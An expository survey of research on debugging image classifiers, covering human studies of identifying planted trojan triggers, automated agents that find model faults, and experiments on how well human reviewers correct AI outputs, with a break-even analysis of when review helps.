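Heatmaps are also limited to explaining images somebody already has. If a model fails whenever a fork is in the picture and nobody has tested it on a picture with a fork, no heatmap will reveal the problem. Feature synthesis tools get around this by creating new images. They start with a random image or patch, adjust it repeatedly to raise the model's score for a chosen label, and show the result to a person. If forks make a model label a picture "cicada", an image adjusted to raise the "cicada" score may look like a fork.

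*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could use such images to identify trojans, faults planted in a model so that a particular visual feature triggers a wrong answer. The model sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. It contained 12 trojans with triggers that people can see and name. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji; four were objects in the scene, such as a fork; and four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin.

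For each trojan, participants saw ten images from one of nine tools and chose the trigger from eight options. The options were pictures when the trigger was a patch or a style, and words when it was an object. A hundred people judged each tool's images, and another hundred saw the images from all nine tools together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

With the best single tool, people identified 49% of the triggers correctly. If everyone who did not recognise a trigger guessed at random, people truly recognised about 42%. The group that saw images from all nine tools did slightly better than any other group, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers found it hard to predict which tools would succeed with which triggers, so they recommend using several.

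A score of 49% is impressive for members of the public who knew nothing about the model and had only a row of strange pictures to work from. But the survey removed most of the difficulty of debugging, because participants knew that there was a trigger, that it affected a particular label, and that it was one of eight possibilities. A developer looking at the same pictures would have to work all of this out alone.

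The researchers also tested 16 heatmap methods on an easier task, using images that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how well each heatmap matched the position of the patch. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any information about the model.

They also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People identified the triggers better and more consistently than CLIP did. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since CLIP came out in 2021 and current models interpret pictures far better.

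### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a public contest, which Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Teams had six months to produce images or captions that would help people beat the 49% score on the same 12 triggers. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organisers' web page, lists four successful entries and credits Yun and colleagues with the new record.

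The runner-up, a tool called FEUD, generates an image of the suspected trigger, has another model describe it in words, and then uses an image generator to make it look more realistic. Its results for each trigger, reported in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), average 45%, so only the winning entry beat the old record. The table groups these results by the kind of trigger.

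| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers fooled the model | How often people recognised them with FEUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji leads to "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% | 59% |
| Object | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31% to 43% | 63% |
| Style | Elephant-skin texture leads to "ice cream" | 82% to 100% | 12.5% |

People did no better than chance at recognising the style triggers, even though these fooled the model almost every time. The object triggers fooled it less than half the time, but people recognised them much more easily. A fault can therefore have a strong effect on a model and still be hard to find. Styles may be difficult because they affect the whole image, so people can't point to a single thing. The competition report suggests that either current tools can't reproduce styles well or these styles are too hard for untrained people to recognise.

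Results varied widely around the averages for patches and objects. With FEUD, 92% of people recognised the clownfish patch, but only 17% recognised the strawberry. Among the objects, 88% recognised the sandwich and 3% the apple. A score of 3% is far below chance, which means the images pointed people to a wrong answer, and a developer who trusted them would look for the wrong fault. FEUD's caption for the apple described someone holding a blue and green object.

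One reason for such failures is that many legitimate features can produce the same label as the planted one. The jaguar style made the model answer "vizsla", a breed of dog. When FEUD searched for images that produced that answer, its caption described a dog standing in grass, which is a good reason to answer "vizsla" but does not reveal the trojan. Tagade and Rumbelow reported the same problem with their tool, another competition entry. Features the model had learned properly tended to hide the planted ones.

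The second part of the competition was closer to real debugging. The organisers had planted four more triggers, all objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They asked the teams to name them by any method, with no list of options. Yun's team and the researcher Nicolson found all four. Two other teams found three, and a fifth found only the spoon.

That makes 15 correct answers out of 20, but MIT CSAIL lists only successful entries, so the success rate among everyone who tried may be lower. The results show what specialists can find when they have full access to the model and know how many faults it has and which wrong answer each one produces.

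One team wrongly guessed that the trigger for "punching bag" was boxing gloves and that the trigger for "drum" was a barrel. Both are sensible associations that a model without a trojan might also have, so to recognise a trojan, a person has to know which of a model's associations are abnormal.

The two entries that found all four triggers dealt with this problem by comparing the faulty model with a clean one. Nicolson's looked for concepts that affected the faulty model's answer but not the clean model's. Yun's also used differences between the two models' predictions. This works well when a clean version exists, but a developer who has trained a single model on flawed data usually doesn't have one. Another model trained on the same data would probably have the same flaw.

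### Are planted faults like real ones?

Casper and colleagues warn that real debugging may be much harder than their benchmark. A trojan usually creates a strong link between one feature and one answer, while a real fault may be weak or depend on several features at once. The researchers also chose triggers that the public would recognise, but a real fault could involve a slight blur or a camera setting that nobody has a name for.

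The resemblance between planted and natural faults may be close enough to be useful. Reese and colleagues' report covers TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, launched in 2019 to detect trojans. The programme found that models often develop similar weaknesses on their own. A model that has always seen cows on grass, for example, may come to depend on the grass. The report calls these weaknesses "natural trojans" and notes that an attacker could exploit them in the same way as planted ones. Some of the programme's methods for detecting sabotage can therefore help find ordinary flaws too.

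Natural faults may even be easier for people to find in one way, because common sense can suggest them. Anyone can guess that a model might confuse cows with grass, but nobody would have reason to suspect that a fork in an image makes it predict a cicada. Common sense can also mislead a reviewer. A radiologist who finds that a model responds to a surgical clip may think this reasonable, since patients with clips are more likely to have been ill, and not realize that the model would miss the disease in patients without one.

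The problem is hard to measure in real models because nobody has a complete list of their faults. *SpurLens* (2025) notes that an earlier search of ImageNet, in which people helped identify spurious features, found none for nearly two thirds of the categories. Either those categories had no important spurious features or the search missed them. Researchers can tell the difference when they plant the faults themselves.

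Tests with planted faults also don't show whether people can tell a fault from an unusual but valid pattern. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) explains that a medical model that behaves unusually on a few images may have learned a spurious correlation, or may be using valid clinical evidence that is rarely needed. An expert often has to inspect the images to decide which. Every question in the trojan surveys had a real trigger as its answer, so the surveys measured something like a catch rate but had no equivalent of the wrongful override rate. A person who saw faults everywhere would waste a developer's time and might lead the developer to remove something useful from the model.

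### Sorting failures automatically

Software can narrow the search by grouping images on which a model does badly. One approach, which predates 2025, is to collect the images a model has misclassified, caption them, and look for recurring words. If "snow" appears in most of the captions for mislabelled huskies, a developer can test whether snow is causing the errors.

*SpurLens* tests vision-language models more directly. Given a list of objects that might act as spurious cues, it uses an object detector to sort photographs by how clearly each cue appears. It then compares how often the model recognises the target with and without the cue. If a model recognises a fire hydrant more reliably beside a pavement, the pavement is probably influencing its answer. The software reports the cue with the largest difference.

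Such a comparison can only find cues that are on the list. It also can't show by itself that the cue causes the difference, since photographs with a pavement may also show the hydrant more clearly. A person looking through both sets could notice this clearer view if the sets are small enough to inspect and the photographs within a set share an obvious feature.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method meant to spare people from inspecting explanations one by one, which becomes impractical with a thousand categories. The method maps how the concepts a model has learned influence one another, then picks out those that the model relies on for a category but that rarely occur with it in unbiased data. The paper gives examples for freight cars and hummingbirds.

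A statistically sound group of failures is of little use to a developer who can't tell what its members share. The trojan surveys show how this can happen, because the tools generated images that strongly affected the model, yet people often could not name the feature responsible. To test these methods fairly, researchers would show people the groups, ask them to describe the fault, and check whether their descriptions predict the model's errors on new photographs. They would also include random groups of failures, because people often see patterns where there are none.

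### AI agents that form and test hypotheses

AI agents can run exactly this sort of check on their own ideas. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent called SAIA around Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. A person gives it a vision model and something the model is supposed to recognise, such as a pedestrian. SAIA then works as follows:

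1. It proposes features the model might rely on, such as the background or the person's pose.
2. It generates or edits images to change one of these features and records how the model's score changes.
3. It writes down a conclusion, such as "the model relies on crosswalks".
4. It generates new images with and without the feature, and checks whether the model's scores differ as predicted.
5. If they don't, it revises the conclusion and starts again, for up to ten rounds. It usually stops after two to four.

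The people testing the dog classifier could not do the second and fourth steps. Even if a heatmap looked wrong to them, they had no way to put the dog on another background and see whether the label changed.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models to which they had added a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of three other automated methods. For strong dependences, a language model used to judge which description was closer to the truth chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% that would be a tie.

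SAIA did worse when a model depended on more than one feature. If the model needed two features together, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach, SAIA identified both in 80% of cases. If either feature was enough, it identified both in only 20%, probably because it stopped looking once it had found one. These percentages are rough because there were only five models of each kind. A human debugger could easily make the same mistake by stopping after finding one fault that explains the errors.

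The agent also had more trouble with dependences that ran against stereotype, such as an apron detector's stronger response to aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the language model's own biases limited the range of hypotheses.

SAIA also found faults that nobody had planted. CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This is progress, because Casper's team had complained in 2023 that interpretability tools had found few previously unknown bugs. YOLOv8 might miss people who cross the road elsewhere, but SAIA tested its conclusions on artificial images, so a developer would want to confirm the effect on real street scenes. People still have to decide whether a dependence is harmful.

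Agents have since become good at finding another class of fault. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 on faults that arise when engineers move a vision model to a new system. The new system might send the model images with red and blue swapped, or store some of its parameters in the wrong order. The model still runs, and its outputs can look plausible. In Adebayo's classification, these are mostly faults in the parameters or the inputs, whereas SAIA looks for the kind of dependence that comes from training data.

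The agent could read the model's parameters and run the model on up to 50 batches of images. In most rounds, it did not know whether the model had a fault. It correctly identified what had gone wrong and where in 124 of 162 faulty models (77%), and it repaired 123. It raised no false alarms on 21 sound models, but with so small a sample the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 13%. The diagnoses are weaker evidence than the repairs, because the AI assistant that ran the experiments also judged whether the diagnoses were correct. The researchers measured the repairs by the model's performance on images the agent had never seen.

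The agent's main advantage was in finding unfamiliar faults. It succeeded in all 15 attempts on five kinds of fault that the researchers' repair programs did not cover. A program written afterwards, with knowledge of the earlier faults and the agent's solutions, succeeded in four of those attempts. When the kind of fault was known in advance, a simple program did almost as well as the agent.

The agent missed small faults, especially in a vision transformer, a newer type of network. It judged some of these models sound even though the faults had lowered their accuracy by one to three percentage points. When the researchers gave it a record of how the model's layers normally behaved, it no longer missed these faults. A clean model had helped the winning competition entries in much the same way. The agent also had trouble when one fault hid another, as SAIA did when either of two features was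 enough.

Neither experiment gave the same models to human engineers, so we can't directly compare them with the agents. Comparing the 77% with the 49% from the trojan survey would be misleading, because the survey participants were untrained, could not run any tests, and were looking for a different kind of fault. Human engineers with the same access as the agent might also find most of the swapped colours and misplaced parameters, though probably not as quickly.

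*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with human experts on the related task of explaining what a model's internal components do. The agent appeared competitive with the experts on six tasks from the research literature. But the researchers found that the experts' explanations were sometimes subjective or incomplete, so a disagreement did not always mean that the agent was wrong. The agent may also have remembered or guessed published answers instead of working them out. Li and Cai's team partly guarded against this by testing their agent on a privately modified model whose parameters it could not have seen before, and it repaired eight of nine faults. To compare people and agents fairly, researchers would need to plant new faults in such a model, include some models without faults, and give both sides the same tools and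 time.

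## When reviewers find an error, do they correct it properly?

A reviewer who recognises that an output is wrong still has to decide what to do about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 study from Ankara University, measured these two steps separately. Twenty radiology residents each read 15 fictional breast imaging cases that came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. They gave every case a BI-RADS category and chose between annual screening, a short-term follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy. In half of the 300 readings, the researchers had replaced a reasonable estimate with one 33 to 80 percentage points away from it.

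When the AI showed a wrong estimate, the residents still chose the right category in 93 of 150 readings. But in 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they then chose the plan that fit the wrong estimate. For example, a resident might correctly classify a lump as benign but order a biopsy because the AI put the risk of cancer at 70%.

Many residents seem to have had doubts about the wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 4 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. These medians don't show whether the 18 bad plans came from residents who doubted the estimate or from those who believed it.

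The cases were reports written by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists, so the residents never had to find anything in an image. They also never worked without AI, and some of the 18 might have chosen the wrong plan anyway. Residents chose the right plan in 84.0% of readings with a right estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one, which is better evidence that the estimates mattered. Nearly all of the drop came from the ten early-stage residents, whose rate fell from 77.3% to 45.3%.

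The researchers also argue that plans are more vulnerable than categories, because the opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right plan, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. Their own totals contradict this. Residents chose the right plan in 101 of the 150 readings with a wrong estimate, and at most 75 of those could also have had the right category (93 minus 18). At least 26 readings, or 17%, therefore had a wrong category but the right plan. Mismatches therefore occurred in both directions. When the estimate was right, early-stage residents chose the right plan for 23 of 25 malignant readings but the right category for only 11, perhaps because a high risk score was enough for them to order a biopsy.

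### When correcting takes more work than accepting

Most review software makes it easier to accept an output than to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025) tested whether the extra work discourages people from rejecting outputs. They gave 2,784 crowd workers in the United States ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also had to type the right value whenever they rejected the AI's.

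People who had to type rejected fewer values, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the score contained an error, so accuracy could rise only if the share of right values rejected fell by more than the share of wrong values rejected. The typing requirement apparently made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at telling right values from wrong. Some may also have looked for the right value and found that the AI had already given it.

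Beck and colleagues call the effect a "weak tendency". Missing a few errors may be acceptable in routine statistics if reviewers make fewer needless changes, but probably not in cancer screening.

The experiment doesn't show how many errors people fixed, because the researchers counted a rejection as correct whatever value the person typed. Some errors would have been hard to fix. People rejected 82% of values with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category of emissions. They rejected only 31% of values that broke the rules on what a company should count. For one table, the AI's value was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with emissions accounting, and only 21% of people accepted it. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

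The reviewers in this study checked documents, not photographs. The effect of the extra work probably carries over to image labelling, since survey researchers have long known that people avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions. The extra work can also be much greater with images. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), people took an average of 44 seconds to draw a box around an object in a photograph, while accepting a box takes one keystroke. The slight gain in accuracy may not carry over, because a box, unlike a number in a table, can be a little off, and a reviewer who wants to avoid redrawing it can easily decide it is good enough.

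### Moving, removing and adding boxes

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct the boxes that a detector had drawn on photographs of traffic. The detector's boxes overlapped the true ones by 86.9% on average, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. People spent about 27 seconds on each photograph and raised the overlap to 88.3%. That closes about a tenth of the gap to 100%, although nobody would reach 100% because two careful people rarely draw exactly the same box.

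People tended to adjust boxes that already fitted well and leave alone those whose position the detector was least sure of, which needed the most correction. A second group, who saw the uncertain boxes outlined in red and the certain ones in blue, edited more of the uncertain boxes and reached 89.0% in slightly less time. So people could improve the difficult boxes but had not been choosing them without the colours. The colours helped only a little, though, and the overall gain in quality was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the boxes' initial quality.

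In *OpenVeil*, Yang and Hostens (2026) describe a much faster kind of correction. They wanted to publish 1,173 videos of calves in Dutch barns, and first had to hide every person in them. One model proposed boxes around anything that might be a person, a second model discarded the unlikely ones, and one of the two authors reviewed a selection of frames. The reviewer's recorded decisions cover 3,194 frames, on which the models had proposed 6,362 boxes. The reviewer kept 4,599 of these (moving 38), removed 1,763 and added 18.

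The reviewer spent a median of 0.6 seconds on each frame. A few frames took much longer, so the average over the 2.4 hours of work was about 2.7 seconds. When Taib and colleagues tracked the eyes of breast-screening readers, a single fixation lasted almost 0.6 seconds. At the median speed, the reviewer had time for perhaps one or two glances before pressing a key.

A glance may be enough to see that a box contains a calf. The reviewer also knew the barns and the software well, and many frames must have been simple. But a glance is a poor way to find a person the models missed. In a set of 145 people from the same barns, only 48 were fully visible. For another 42, only the lower body was visible, such as a pair of boots behind a pen wall, and for three, only an arm or a hand.

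The reviewer's 18 additions could mean that the models missed almost nobody, or that the reviewer missed the same people they did. Yang and Hostens had set the models to propose too many boxes rather than too few, which favours the first explanation. They also report that the models covered all 172 people in a test set of 731 frames. But the same author had built that test set by checking the models' proposals, and 168 of the 172 boxes came from the first model's suggestions. Yang and Hostens acknowledge that their figures leave out anyone whom both the models and the reviewer missed. A second person could have provided an independent count by searching the frames without the boxes.

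For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), researchers had people relabel four well-known collections of photographs, drawing boxes around objects and naming them in separate steps. In the part of the COCO collection they examined, the number of labelled objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Some of the increase came from groups and regions that the original labellers had left out deliberately, not by mistake.

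Removing a box in OpenVeil took one key, while moving one meant dragging its edges. The reviewer removed 46 boxes for each one moved, but the difference in effort may not be the reason, because the models produced many false boxes by design and a loosely placed mosaic still hides a person. The tool also didn't record many of the reviewer's acceptances. It logged decisions for 622 of the 3,004 frames that the reviewer checked after AI agents had labelled them for training. The other 2,382 needed no change, according to the paper, but nobody can check how long the reviewer looked at them.

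Doctors who plan radiotherapy do similar work when they adjust an outline that AI has drawn around a tumour or an organ. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, physicians agreed with each other more closely when they adjusted AI outlines than when they drew their own. Closer agreement is an improvement if the AI's outline is good, but physicians would also agree if they all left the same mistake in place. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* interprets similar results as a sign that physicians tend to follow the AI's outline, and notes that earlier studies had not examined whether this depends on how accurate the outline is.

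### Correcting a model's explanation

All of these reviewers corrected outputs and left the model as it was. With explanatory interactive learning, a person can try to correct the model itself:

1. The software selects some images and shows the model's answer for each, with an explanation such as a highlighted region.
2. The person confirms the explanation or corrects it, for instance by marking the snow around a husky as irrelevant.
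3. The software retrains the model with this feedback.

During ordinary training, software adjusts a model to reduce a penalty for wrong labels. One common form of explanatory interactive learning adds a second penalty:

total penalty = penalty for wrong labels + λ × penalty for relying on the marked regions

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the second penalty counts. The model can keep using the snow if λ is too low, and it may label fewer images correctly if λ is so high that training puts avoiding the marked regions ahead of accuracy. The method works only if people's corrections are good.

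*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on such corrections, with 713 participants in total. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed where a model had found it. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The model was fictitious, and the researchers had placed the boxes. In the first experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes were exactly right, eight covered a quarter of the face, and eight missed the face completely.

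On average, then, the boxes covered 65% of the face area at the start and about 76% after people had adjusted them. Pesenti and colleagues consider the feedback generally satisfactory, but the gain came entirely from the easier half of the photographs, where coverage rose from 65% to 88%. On the difficult half it fell slightly, to 62%. People moved misplaced boxes closer to the faces, but they also moved correct boxes away from them. On difficult photographs, boxes that had started out correct covered only 67% of the face area on average afterwards. The second experiment had a similar result. In its final session, coverage on difficult photographs went from 67.5% to 66%.

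The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told people to move any box that could be slightly better placed. With more time or sharper pictures, people might also have left more correct boxes alone. The damage to a real model could be smaller than these averages imply. If different people misplace a box in different directions, their errors may partly cancel out in training, whereas a model with a spurious correlation makes the same error every time. The researchers had no model to retrain, so the experiments can't show whether this happens.

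Pesenti and colleagues were mainly interested in order effects, where the sequence in which people see things changes their judgement. An earlier experiment had found that people who first saw a system succeed later relied on it too much, and that people who first saw it fail underrated it. To test this, they varied when the errors appeared. In their first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

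The order in which people met the model's errors made little difference. On difficult photographs where the model's box was misplaced, people who had met most of the errors early ended up with a box that overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. This suggests that they relied slightly less on the model. All three groups gave the model almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness.

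In the first session of the second experiment, the groups saw models of different quality. They then heard that the model had been updated, and in the second session everyone saw the same photographs and boxes. The first model's quality had no effect on how much people agreed with the updated one, and only a tiny effect on their accuracy. People may have judged the updated model afresh. In Beck's experiment, it also made no difference whether the AI's first three values were all right or all wrong. Both teams tested people for a single short sitting, so months of good performance might still make a reviewer less critical.

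### Deleting a concept and retraining

A concept bottleneck model is easier to correct in one respect, because a person can inspect both stages of its decision. The first stage scores how strongly concepts such as "hooked seabird beak" or "lake" appear in an image. The second multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds the results to get a score for each label. A person who sees that "lake" counts towards "waterbird" can delete the "lake" concept, which sets its weight to zero.

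Deleting a misleading concept may not be enough. Suppose a model for recognising waterbirds gives the beak a weight of 1 and the lake a weight of 3. Without the lake, the model has to rely mainly on the beak, which has little weight, so it may start to miss waterbirds. Other concepts, such as "harbor", may also carry much of the same information as the deleted one.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, ran six debugging sessions with computer science graduate students. The students worked with two kinds of model, one that showed its concepts as small patches of training photographs and one that named them in words. Both kinds classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and pets as cats or dogs. The training photographs contained known spurious correlations. For instance, most waterbirds were in front of water. The students marked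 every concept they thought was irrelevant to the task.

The researchers then tried three ways of using these choices. They deleted the concepts, deleted them and retrained the model in the ordinary way, or used a new retraining method called CBDebug. The new method has four steps:

1. It scores every training photograph on the deleted concepts, to find out which ones show a lake or a forest.
2. It gives more weight to photographs that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on grass.
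3. It mixes pictures of the deleted concepts into photographs that follow the pattern, such as a patch of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water.
4. It retrains the model on the result.

To calculate the weights in the second step, the software shuffles the labels among the photographs, which breaks any link between labels and backgrounds. It then trains a small model to estimate the probability η that a pairing of label and background came from the shuffled set. The weight is η / (1 − η). A waterbird on grass is more common after shuffling, so it might have an η of 0.75 and a weight of 3. A waterbird on a lake with an η of 0.25 would have a weight of about 0.33.

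The table shows accuracy on whichever group of photographs each model handled worst, since average accuracy can hide a reliance on backgrounds.

| Concepts and task | Original model | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | Deleted, then CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, pets | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
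| Words, pets | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Deleting the concepts helped the patch models slightly but made the word models much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because the word models had only about 10 to 30 concepts, while the patch models had 100 to 200. Ordinary retraining let the fault return in a new form. In one bird model, it replaced the deleted background concepts with others, including "water" and "bamboo". In all four cases, the students' choices helped most with CBDebug, which changed what the model could learn from the photographs.

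The sample was very small, with six sessions covering three trained copies of each model and two students per copy. Results for the word-based bird model varied widely between sessions. The two students agreed well about patches, at 97.9% for birds and 82.4% for pets, but about words they agreed only 51.4% of the time for birds and 44.8% for pets. If these figures are the share of concepts on which both gave the same verdict, two people choosing at random would have agreed about as often. The researchers point out that retraining worked despite the disagreement. That is good news for the method, but it doesn't show how much the students' particular choices contributed. A comparison with concepts deleted at random would have helped to show this.

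GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI language model, did about as well as the students at choosing concepts for the word models. After CBDebug, accuracy on the worst group was 58.3% for birds and 87.5% for pets with GPT-3.5-turbo's choices, compared with 51.9% and 89.3% with the students'. The task was easy for both, because a lake is obviously not part of a bird, and the researchers had deliberately added some suspicious concepts to the list.

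Errors on medical images were harder to fix. The researchers also tested a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, and that rulers, hair and ink marks in the photographs could mislead. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the concepts, and no students or dermatologists took part. The researchers measured how often the model would score a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. On photographs meant to expose the model's reliance on such features, this rose from 39% to 58% after CBDebug.

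## Does a human reviewer still help when the model is rarely wrong?

Reviewers correct some of a model's errors, but they also change some correct outputs to wrong ones. In experiments by Pesenti and colleagues, these two effects roughly cancelled out on difficult photographs. With a more accurate model, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to make wrong. A reviewer who improves a weaker model's results can therefore worsen a better model's results, even if she works the same way.

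### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of outputs that the model gets wrong, h the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f her wrongful override rate. After review, the remaining errors are the ones she let through, e(1 − h), plus the ones she introduced, (1 − e)f:

error after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the total if she fixes more outputs than she spoils, which means that eh has to be greater than (1 − e)f. Solving for e gives the break-even condition:

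e > f / (h + f)

Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer corrects 70% of its errors.

| Wrongful override rate | Model errors left | Errors added | Total after review | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60% | 0.98% | 1.58% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0.60% | 1.96% | 2.56% | 2.8% |

Over 10,000 outputs, the reviewer fixes 140 errors at either override rate. She spoils 98 correct outputs at the lower rate and 196 at the higher one, so at the higher rate the results contain more errors than if nobody had checked them.

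Few reviewers could catch even 70% of errors while overriding only 1% of correct outputs. That takes a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.85, and the untrained reviewers tested by Edakoth and colleagues reached 1.81 on the easiest false face matches. On the hardest, they caught 79% of the false matches but also rejected 33% of the true ones. At those rates, review reduces errors only when more than about 29% of the algorithm's matches are wrong (0.33 / (0.79 + 0.33)). If 75% were wrong, as in the experiment, reviewers would cut the error rate to 24%. If 1% were wrong, they would raise it to 33%.

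The 33% comes from unusually hard true matches, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. If reviewers wrongly rejected only 1% of ordinary true matches and still caught 79% of the false ones, the break-even point would be 1.25%.

Whether a system is above or below that point depends on its use as well as its accuracy. At a passport check, nearly everyone carries their own passport, so false matches make up a tiny share of all matches, and an algorithm can be far below the break-even point. A police search might compare one picture with a million faces. Even at a threshold that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million, the same algorithm would produce about one false match per search on average. About half of the matches are wrong if the suspect is in the database, and all of them are wrong if he isn't, so the algorithm can be far above the break-even point.

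### When one mistake is worse than another

The break-even condition treats all mistakes as equally bad. To drop that assumption, let R be the number of wrongful overrides that would do as much harm as one uncorrected error. Review reduces the total harm if

R > (1 − e)f / (eh)

For the reviewer who overrides 2% of correct outputs, the right-hand side is 1.4. She introduces more errors than she corrects, but her review still reduces total harm if an uncorrected error is more than 1.4 times as harmful as a correct output she spoils.

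The required ratio rises quickly as models improve. If one face match in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers who performed as they did on the hard face pairs would reject about 417 honest people for every impostor they stopped. An airport might accept that if a rejected traveller only had to show a second document, but not if he missed his flight.

In medicine, checking for a model's false positives can have very different results from checking for its false negatives. In a hypothetical breast-screening programme of 10,000 women, 40 have cancer, and an AI system marks 80% of the cancers and 6% of the healthy women. It marks 32 cancers and about 598 healthy women, so 95% of the marked scans are false alarms, and almost any radiologist who checks them will reduce the number of errors. The other 9,370 scans contain eight cancers. A radiologist who found half of these and recalled 1% of the healthy women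 would find four cancers and cause 94 unnecessary recalls. This is a net increase of 90 errors, but many people would still want her to read those scans, since a recall usually means more tests and a missed cancer can be fatal.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a retrospective study of 30,724 Norwegian screening examinations, in which researchers estimated what would happen if radiologists read only the scans that AI had rated high-risk. The radiologists' reading would fall by about 70%, and the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. That 2.7% is roughly what human reading of the low-risk scans had contributed. Whether it justifies the work depends on the value of R and on what else the radiologists could do with their time.

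### People miss more when there is less to find

These calculations keep h and f fixed as the model improves, but in practice both tend to fall. People become less ready to report something when they rarely find it, so they miss a larger share of the cases that occur. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage check that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a face-matching experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched pairs, those showing two different people, when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were.

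Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more biased towards answering that there was no target, but their ability to tell whether one was present did not reliably change. The average shift in bias was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although the smaller studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals were as susceptible to this shift as novices.

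A leading explanation is that searchers demand more evidence before they call something a target and stop looking sooner. Eye-tracking research supports the idea that they stop sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare. Their attention may also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

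The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service, over nine months so that cancer would remain rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their normal work than in the session. Interruptions and tiredness in the clinic, rather than the rarity of cancer, may account for part of the difference.

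A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible is right to become less suspicious when the model is rarely wrong. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.81 who checks a model that errs 2% of the time will have the fewest total errors if she rejects an output only when the evidence against it is overwhelming. She would then catch about 11% of the model's errors and override about 0.1% of its correct outputs, which would lower the error rate from 2% to 1.9%. So if all mistakes count equally, a reviewer with this much skill can barely improve on the model's own error rate.

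The shift is more worrying when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, because the reviewer should then stay suspicious. Incentives can help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but prevalence still had more influence than reward.

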